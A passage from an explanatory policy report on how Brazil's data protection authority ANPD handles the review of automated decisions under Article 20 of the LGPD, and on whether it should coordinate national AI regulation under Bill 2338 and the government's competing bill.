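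The two projects also overlap, because the rights item still covers Article 20 and is meant to standardise procedures and deadlines. If ANPD keeps to this timetable, it will set deadlines for reviews before deciding whether a person must take part in them. A bank could build an automated review process in 2027 to meet the new deadlines, then have to redesign it a few years later if ANPD requires human involvement. ANPD could avoid this by moving the Article 20 provisions out of the rights regulation, but applicants would wait even longer for a deadline.

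These dates may slip. In a technical note explaining the plan, ANPD (2026) reported that it had completed only one of the 19 items on its 2025–2026 agenda. Another 17 were in progress, and it had not started work on the use of data for credit protection. ANPD has also taken on new duties under a 2025 law protecting children online and 2026 decrees on internet platforms. Nine of the 17 items in the new plan concern children's rights and online safety.

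According to the same note, ANPD has added measures against bias in automated processing to the plan, but none of the 17 items is devoted to bias. The item on facial recognition mentions discrimination. The one on automated decisions does not, which is surprising because discrimination is the only thing Article 20 expressly allows ANPD to audit for.

### Enforcement

ANPD's best-known action on AI concerned training data. In July 2024 it issued a preventive order requiring Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to stop using personal data from Brazil to train generative AI, with a daily fine for disobeying. ANPD considered that Meta had relied on an unsuitable legal basis, had not informed users clearly, had made it too hard for them to exercise their rights, and was processing children's data without proper safeguards. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to make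 changes.

These grounds did not include Article 20. Meta was using people's posts to build a model, and ANPD did not have to show that the model had made a decision about anyone. The order is still relevant to automated decisions because ANPD issued it under the LGPD's general rules, without waiting for a regulation on AI. ANPD could also act against a bank that ignored a request for review, since the duty to review is already in the statute. It would find it harder to penalise a bank that conducted a quick automated review, because there is no rule yet on what a review must involve.

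ANPD has included AI among its enforcement priorities for 2026–2027. This could lead to cases about automated decisions and more cases about training data, like the one against Meta.

According to ANPD's technical note, the enforcement department suggested 15 subjects for the 2027–2028 plan, including biometric data, security incidents, and the use of AI to infer people's behaviour and emotions. ANPD attributes the item on reviewing automated decisions to the 2024 call for input rather than to the department. This is weak evidence that Article 20 seldom arises in enforcement, because the note only summarises the department's suggestions. People may also rarely complain about automated decisions because they don't know that software made them.

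AGU's summary of the rights draft also does not mention a procedure for the discrimination audit. A company that withholds an explanation citing secrecy therefore has little way to tell when ANPD would audit it, what records it would have to produce, or whether the applicant would learn the result.

### The driver and the app

ANPD's draft plan cites court rulings on transport apps as one reason to regulate the review of automated decisions. The leading case is a June 2024 judgment by a panel of the Superior Court of Justice. A driver had sued 99, a ride-hailing company, after it removed him from its app.

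The panel held that the information in a driver's professional profile is personal data, so a driver can invoke Article 20 when a platform uses it to remove him automatically. The platform must tell the driver why it removed him and allow him to contest the decision. If his alleged conduct is serious enough to put passengers or the platform at risk, the platform may suspend him first and hear his defence afterwards. The panel nevertheless rejected this driver's appeal.

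The judgment gives drivers a chance to put their side of the case, which Article 20 does not expressly provide. This is especially useful when a platform accuses a driver of misconduct, because he knows what happened on the trip and can answer the accusation. Nobody has accused Ana of anything, however, and she cannot say what is wrong with the bank's assessment until the bank explains it. If courts extend the same reasoning to credit, they will need to require a good explanation as well as a hearing.

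A driver who depends on the app loses income if he is suspended before the decision is reviewed, and Article 20 sets no deadline for the review. The 30-day limit in ANPD's draft would help, although a month is a long time to go without work for a driver the software has wrongly flagged.

A judgment by one panel does not formally bind lower courts, and it leaves much for ANPD to decide. When ANPD wrote its draft plan two years later, with the transport cases in mind, it still treated the criteria for human intervention as an open question.

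Lawsuits are also an expensive way to settle routine procedures. AGU cites a law firm's 2022 survey, used in ANPD's impact analysis, which found that 20% of LGPD lawsuits involved requests to confirm that an organisation held someone's data or to get access to it. The LGPD already sets deadlines for those requests, so a deadline for reviews would not keep people out of court unless companies also expected ANPD to enforce it.

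## Should ANPD coordinate AI regulation?

Bill 2338 would regulate AI in every sector, so it needs an authority to stop the central bank, the telecoms agency Anatel and other sector regulators from writing incompatible rules. The Senate's version gives that job to ANPD. A second bill, which the government sent to Congress in December 2025, also names ANPD but puts a council of ministers above it and leaves much of the enforcement to the sector regulators.

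### How the SIA would work

Under the Senate's design, the coordinator writes general rules that bind everyone, and each sector regulator writes specific rules for its own market (Palma, 2025, *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*). Where no sector regulator exists, the coordinator regulates alone, as the "residual regulator". Palma, a law professor whose opinion Data Privacy Brasil commissioned, thinks a single "super agency" would be unworkable. She doubts that one authority could have the knowledge or the budget to regulate uses of AI as different as monitoring dams, analysing medical tests and controlling highway traffic. She also sees a considerable risk that the companies it regulated would capture it.

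The government's bill, which Marques Junior (2025) submitted for study to the IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute, sets out the details of this design. A Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of the heads of ANPD and up to five ministries, would be at the top. It would approve strategic guidelines for regulation, and ANPD and the sector regulators would implement them. Two committees, one of companies and civil society and the other of scientists, would advise. The government would decide by decree which sector regulators belong to the system.

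ANPD would issue binding general rules on subjects such as what companies disclose about their AI, how they assess its impact and how they report serious incidents. It would also publish a combined list of high-risk uses and set guidelines on how people exercise their rights. As residual regulator, it could make rules, inspect and punish in any activity that has no sector regulator. Sector regulators would have similar powers in their own fields, where they could also define new high-risk uses, order audits, and relax or waive duties within the council's guidelines.

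### Why there are two bills

The government probably introduced a separate bill because Brazil's constitution allows only the president to propose laws that create or restructure federal executive bodies. Bill 2338 came from a senator, Rodrigo Pacheco (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023), so a company fined by ANPD could have argued that the agency's new powers were void. The second bill also changes the Senate's provisions on the SIA, as Marques Junior notes.

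The Chamber of Deputies received Bill 2338 in March 2025, and its special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing the report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Ribeiro had defended the human review paragraph in 2019, and Pacheco had freed his party's senators to vote for it.

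By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The bill would also require AI developers to pay copyright holders (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026), so deputies must settle more than the choice of coordinator.

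Neither AI bill appears to have reached a vote in the Chamber by 3 December 2026. The Chamber passed a separate bill that day, on competition in digital markets, according to Brasil de Fato's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026).

### ANPD's case for itself

ANPD (2024) argued that it should coordinate AI regulation in amendments it proposed in May 2024 to a Senate draft that left the choice of coordinator to the government. It said that data protection already spans the public and private sectors, and that it had the technical and regulatory expertise to lead. The proposals built on two analyses from 2023, Technical Note 16/2023 and a preliminary study of Bill 2338 that laid the basis for combining sector regulators with a central coordinator.

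Many of the amendments copy the LGPD. ANPD wanted the AI law to adopt the LGPD's daily fines, its way of handling complaints, and its rule that one authority makes the final administrative interpretation of the law. It reasoned that companies would then face an established enforcement system. This is a fair argument for using the LGPD as a model, but a weaker one for choosing ANPD, because another regulator could apply the same rules.

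The amendments never mention Article 20 of the LGPD. Their "art. 20" refers to the first version of Bill 2338. The idea that Article 20 has prepared ANPD to coordinate AI regulation is therefore an inference. The inference is reasonable because the article already requires ANPD to deal with explanations, trade secrets and contested decisions, which the AI bill also covers. But in May 2024 ANPD had only just opened its AI project, so it had little work on the article to cite.

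The government's bill gives ANPD less than it asked for:

| Subject | ANPD's proposals, May 2024 | Government's bill, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Only the coordinator imposes them | Sector regulators in their fields, ANPD elsewhere |
| Interpretation of the law | Coordinator has the final administrative word | Not among the powers listed for ANPD as coordinator |
| New high-risk uses | Coordinator decides, in collaboration with the others | Sector regulators and ANPD decide, each in its own field |
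| Regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) | Coordinator writes the general rules | Sector regulators notify ANPD of their trials, and it may comment |
| Relation to government | No hierarchical subordination | Council of ministers and ANPD's head approves strategic guidelines |

Much of the argument over ANPD is about the powerful coordinator described in the middle column. The coordinator in the government's bill would rely more on persuasion.

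### Does AI regulation mostly concern people?

Critics in the Chamber's debate have objected that ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which most AI applications do not involve. One rough check is the Senate draft of April 2024, which listed 14 purposes that regulators should consider when deciding which systems are high-risk. Twelve of them, including school admissions, hiring, credit scoring, medical diagnosis and border control, normally involve data about identifiable people. The other two are self-driving vehicles and safety systems for infrastructure such as water and electricity networks.

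The law would put its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and most of the high-risk uses it lists involve personal data. This favours ANPD, although the critics may still be right about AI applications in general. However, ANPD had asked the Senate to delete the list because it preferred to judge systems by their impact and specify high-risk uses by regulation.

A regulator also needs expertise beyond familiarity with the data. A hospital's diagnostic software processes patients' records, but judging whether it misses tumours requires medical expertise. The list also includes police analysis of crime data, which the LGPD mostly doesn't cover.

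Palma partly answers this. She describes the coordinator as a generalist that gives the system a common minimum of rights and procedures and only exceptionally deals with the details of a sector. ANPD would rely on the regulator responsible for dams to understand them.

That answer doesn't work for the residual role, in which ANPD would have no specialist regulator to rely on. ANPD could have to regulate AI in agriculture, manufacturing and culture, including systems that process no personal data. The critics would rather have ministries regulate such fields, once the ministries have trained their staff. Ministries would bring some knowledge of each field, but a ministry that promotes an industry may not be a good choice to regulate it.

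General-purpose AI, which companies can build into products in any sector, is further still from ANPD's experience. ANPD asked the Senate to write the law around systemic risks rather than particular techniques, and the April 2024 draft mentioned harm to cybersecurity and elections. Enforcing Article 20 gives a regulator little practice with such risks, because cases start when an individual asks about a decision. If someone uses a model to break into a power company's network, for example, the model has not made a decision about anyone.

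### Unfit or overloaded?

ANPD still has no binding rule on Article 20, the part of the LGPD closest to the AI bill, and this is the obvious evidence against choosing it as coordinator. Overload explains the delay better than a lack of legal power does. Most of ANPD's other projects are also unfinished, and it has taken on new duties to protect children online, while the LGPD both allows and requires it to regulate Article 20.

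Even if the explanation is overload rather than incompetence, it is a concern because ANPD is about to receive more work. The government's bill lists 15 duties for ANPD as coordinator, not counting its work as residual regulator. Extra staff could solve a capacity problem, but only if the new posts came no later than the new duties.

ANPD showed some concern about its capacity in 2024, when it asked for power to handle AI complaints in groups and respond with standard measures, as the LGPD already allows. It warned that without this power, people might expect a regulator as large as the judiciary, able to deal with every complaint individually. Grouping complaints would help ANPD find discrimination, but it would do less for someone like Ana, whose complaint depends on her own illness.

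ANPD also asked for AI rules to go through public hearings and impact analyses, whereas the Senate draft required only a public consultation. These steps improve the rules but take time. If the general AI rules took as long as the regulation on data subjects' rights, which is still unfinished, sector regulators would probably write their own first, and ANPD would then have to reconcile rules that companies had already paid to follow.

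ANPD's record would count more heavily against it if another candidate had a better one. The critics also suggested rotating the SIA's coordinator, but each new coordinator would have to learn the job. A new agency would spend its first years hiring people. Slow rulemaking on Article 20 is a better reason to set deadlines for ANPD and fund it properly than to choose another coordinator.

### Is ANPD independent enough?

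ANPD began as part of the Presidency, which made it a poor supervisor of the government's own use of data. It has since become an independent agency, a status that Law 15.352 of 2026 confirmed. In its 2024 proposals, ANPD asked for the AI coordinator to be free from hierarchical control, with financial autonomy and fixed terms for its directors, pointing out that the coordinator would also regulate the public sector. ANPD now has a much stronger case that it meets these conditions itself.

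The council in the government's bill would partly undo this. If the government appointed all five ministers, they would outnumber ANPD's head five to one. The council could require ANPD to open a review of the list of high-risk uses, and its guidelines would govern when regulators may waive a company's duties. The council would have to consult the other members of the SIA before approving guidelines, but it would not have to follow what they recommend.

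If a ministry on the council used software to refuse welfare benefits, ANPD could ask it what data trained the system and issue recommendations. ANPD would also monitor whether federal bodies met minimum transparency standards. But the ministry would help write the guidelines that ANPD had to implement. ANPD would keep its powers under the LGPD, so a person refused a benefit could still complain to it under Article 20.

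There is a reasonable case for a council, because elected governments should set policy on jobs, industry and research, and a data protection agency has no special authority to balance those aims. The bill could keep that role for ministers while stating that their guidelines do not apply to individual cases or public bodies' duties. ANPD's independence is a good reason to prefer it to a ministry, but the bill as it stands would give ministries considerable influence over it.

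### Two supervisors for one loan

If Ana's refusal came under the new law, her bank would probably answer to the central bank for its AI, but it would still answer to ANPD under Article 20 because the government's bill preserves ANPD's existing powers. The two regulators could disagree about whether a second model's check counts as a genuine review. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warned that a framework meant to provide predictability could create unpredictability if left unchanged.

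In 2024, ANPD proposed having a single interpreter of the law, so that a citizen's rights would not change completely between sectors. That would settle disagreements, but it would put ANPD above the central bank on any question about AI. Palma opposes such a hierarchy and proposes a shared calendar for rulemaking, joint decisions and set procedures for resolving conflicts. The government's bill provides for joint investigations and for agreements between ANPD and the other regulators. Both work best when the regulators already want to cooperate.

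The duplication would remain under a different coordinator. ANPD would still enforce Article 20, the central bank would still supervise banks, and the new coordinator would be a third authority concerned with the same loan decision. For automated decisions about people, this is perhaps the best argument for ANPD, and it holds even if ANPD has enforced Article 20 badly.

The boundary between sectors will cause problems whichever agency coordinates. If a bank uses AI to screen job applicants, the system could fall under the central bank, because the user is a bank, or under ANPD, because hiring has no sector regulator. ANPD warned in 2024 that giving the coordinator "full" powers only where no sector regulator existed would be hard to operate, because someone would first have to decide which cases those were. The government's bill keeps that distinction.

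### Human review returns

Bill 2338 has provisions on explanation, contestation and human review, so it reopens the question of whether a person must review automated decisions, which the 2019 veto had settled for the LGPD. The April 2024 draft, on which ANPD commented, made human involvement depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology, whereas the vetoed paragraph's criteria were the company's size and volume of processing.

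The draft also allowed a company that proved human review impossible to use another effective method, provided it reconsidered the decision in light of the person's arguments and repaired any damage. This exception would not cover review that was merely expensive, so the old objection about cost would still apply to any lender with many applicants.

ANPD proposed strengthening this part of the draft by replacing a right to human "supervision" of decisions with a right to human "intervention or review", and by adding an express right to request review. It argued that supervision is a measure for governing a system and not really a right. The difference matters to applicants because a bank could have an engineer supervise its credit model without anyone ever looking at a particular applicant's case.

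This position seems inconsistent with ANPD's draft regulation under the LGPD, which apparently lets a machine do the review. This may be because Congress itself would create the right to a human reviewer in Bill 2338, whereas under the LGPD, ANPD would be using regulation to restore a duty that the president had removed.

ANPD also said that the people who supervise a high-risk system must understand its limits, know that people tend to trust machines too much, and have the power to override or reverse a result. These requirements are close to Wimmer and Doneda's conditions for meaningful human involvement, but ANPD did not say that the person who reviews an individual complaint must meet them.

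Ana might not qualify for the new right. The April 2024 draft gave these rights to people affected by systems with "relevant legal effects". ANPD proposed to define these effects as legal consequences that change, prevent or extinguish something and that affect fundamental rights. A bank could argue that refusing a loan does not change the applicant's legal position. If that argument succeeded, Ana would have only Article 20, which does not guarantee a human reviewer.

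If she did qualify, the central bank would probably enforce her right to a human reviewer. ANPD would more likely handle a rejected job candidate's case, unless the government made a ministry the regulator for hiring. ANPD would probably also handle the case of a driver removed from a ride-hailing app, since municipalities regulate that service and Bill 2338 counts only federal bodies as sector regulators. These regulators could order audits to check compliance with the law in general, which is a wider power than the audit for discrimination in Article 20.

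Common standards for review would depend partly on whether ANPD's guidelines were binding. Under the government's bill, ANPD would set "guidelines" on how people exercise their rights and binding general rules on companies' obligations. Palma, writing about Bill 2338, recommends that guidelines be only advisory. If Congress took the same view of the government's bill, the central bank could accept a clerk's confirmation as human review even if ANPD's guidelines called for more. ANPD could avoid this by putting the minimum standard in a binding rule, if it could show that the rule was necessary for companies to meet their obligations.

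Another bill could bring back human review through consumer law. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text that includes a right to human review of automated decisions and requires transparency, deletion of data and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). A bank customer such as Ana would probably count as a consumer, but a job candidate or a ride-hailing driver probably would not and would still need Bill 2338 or a stronger rule under Article 20.
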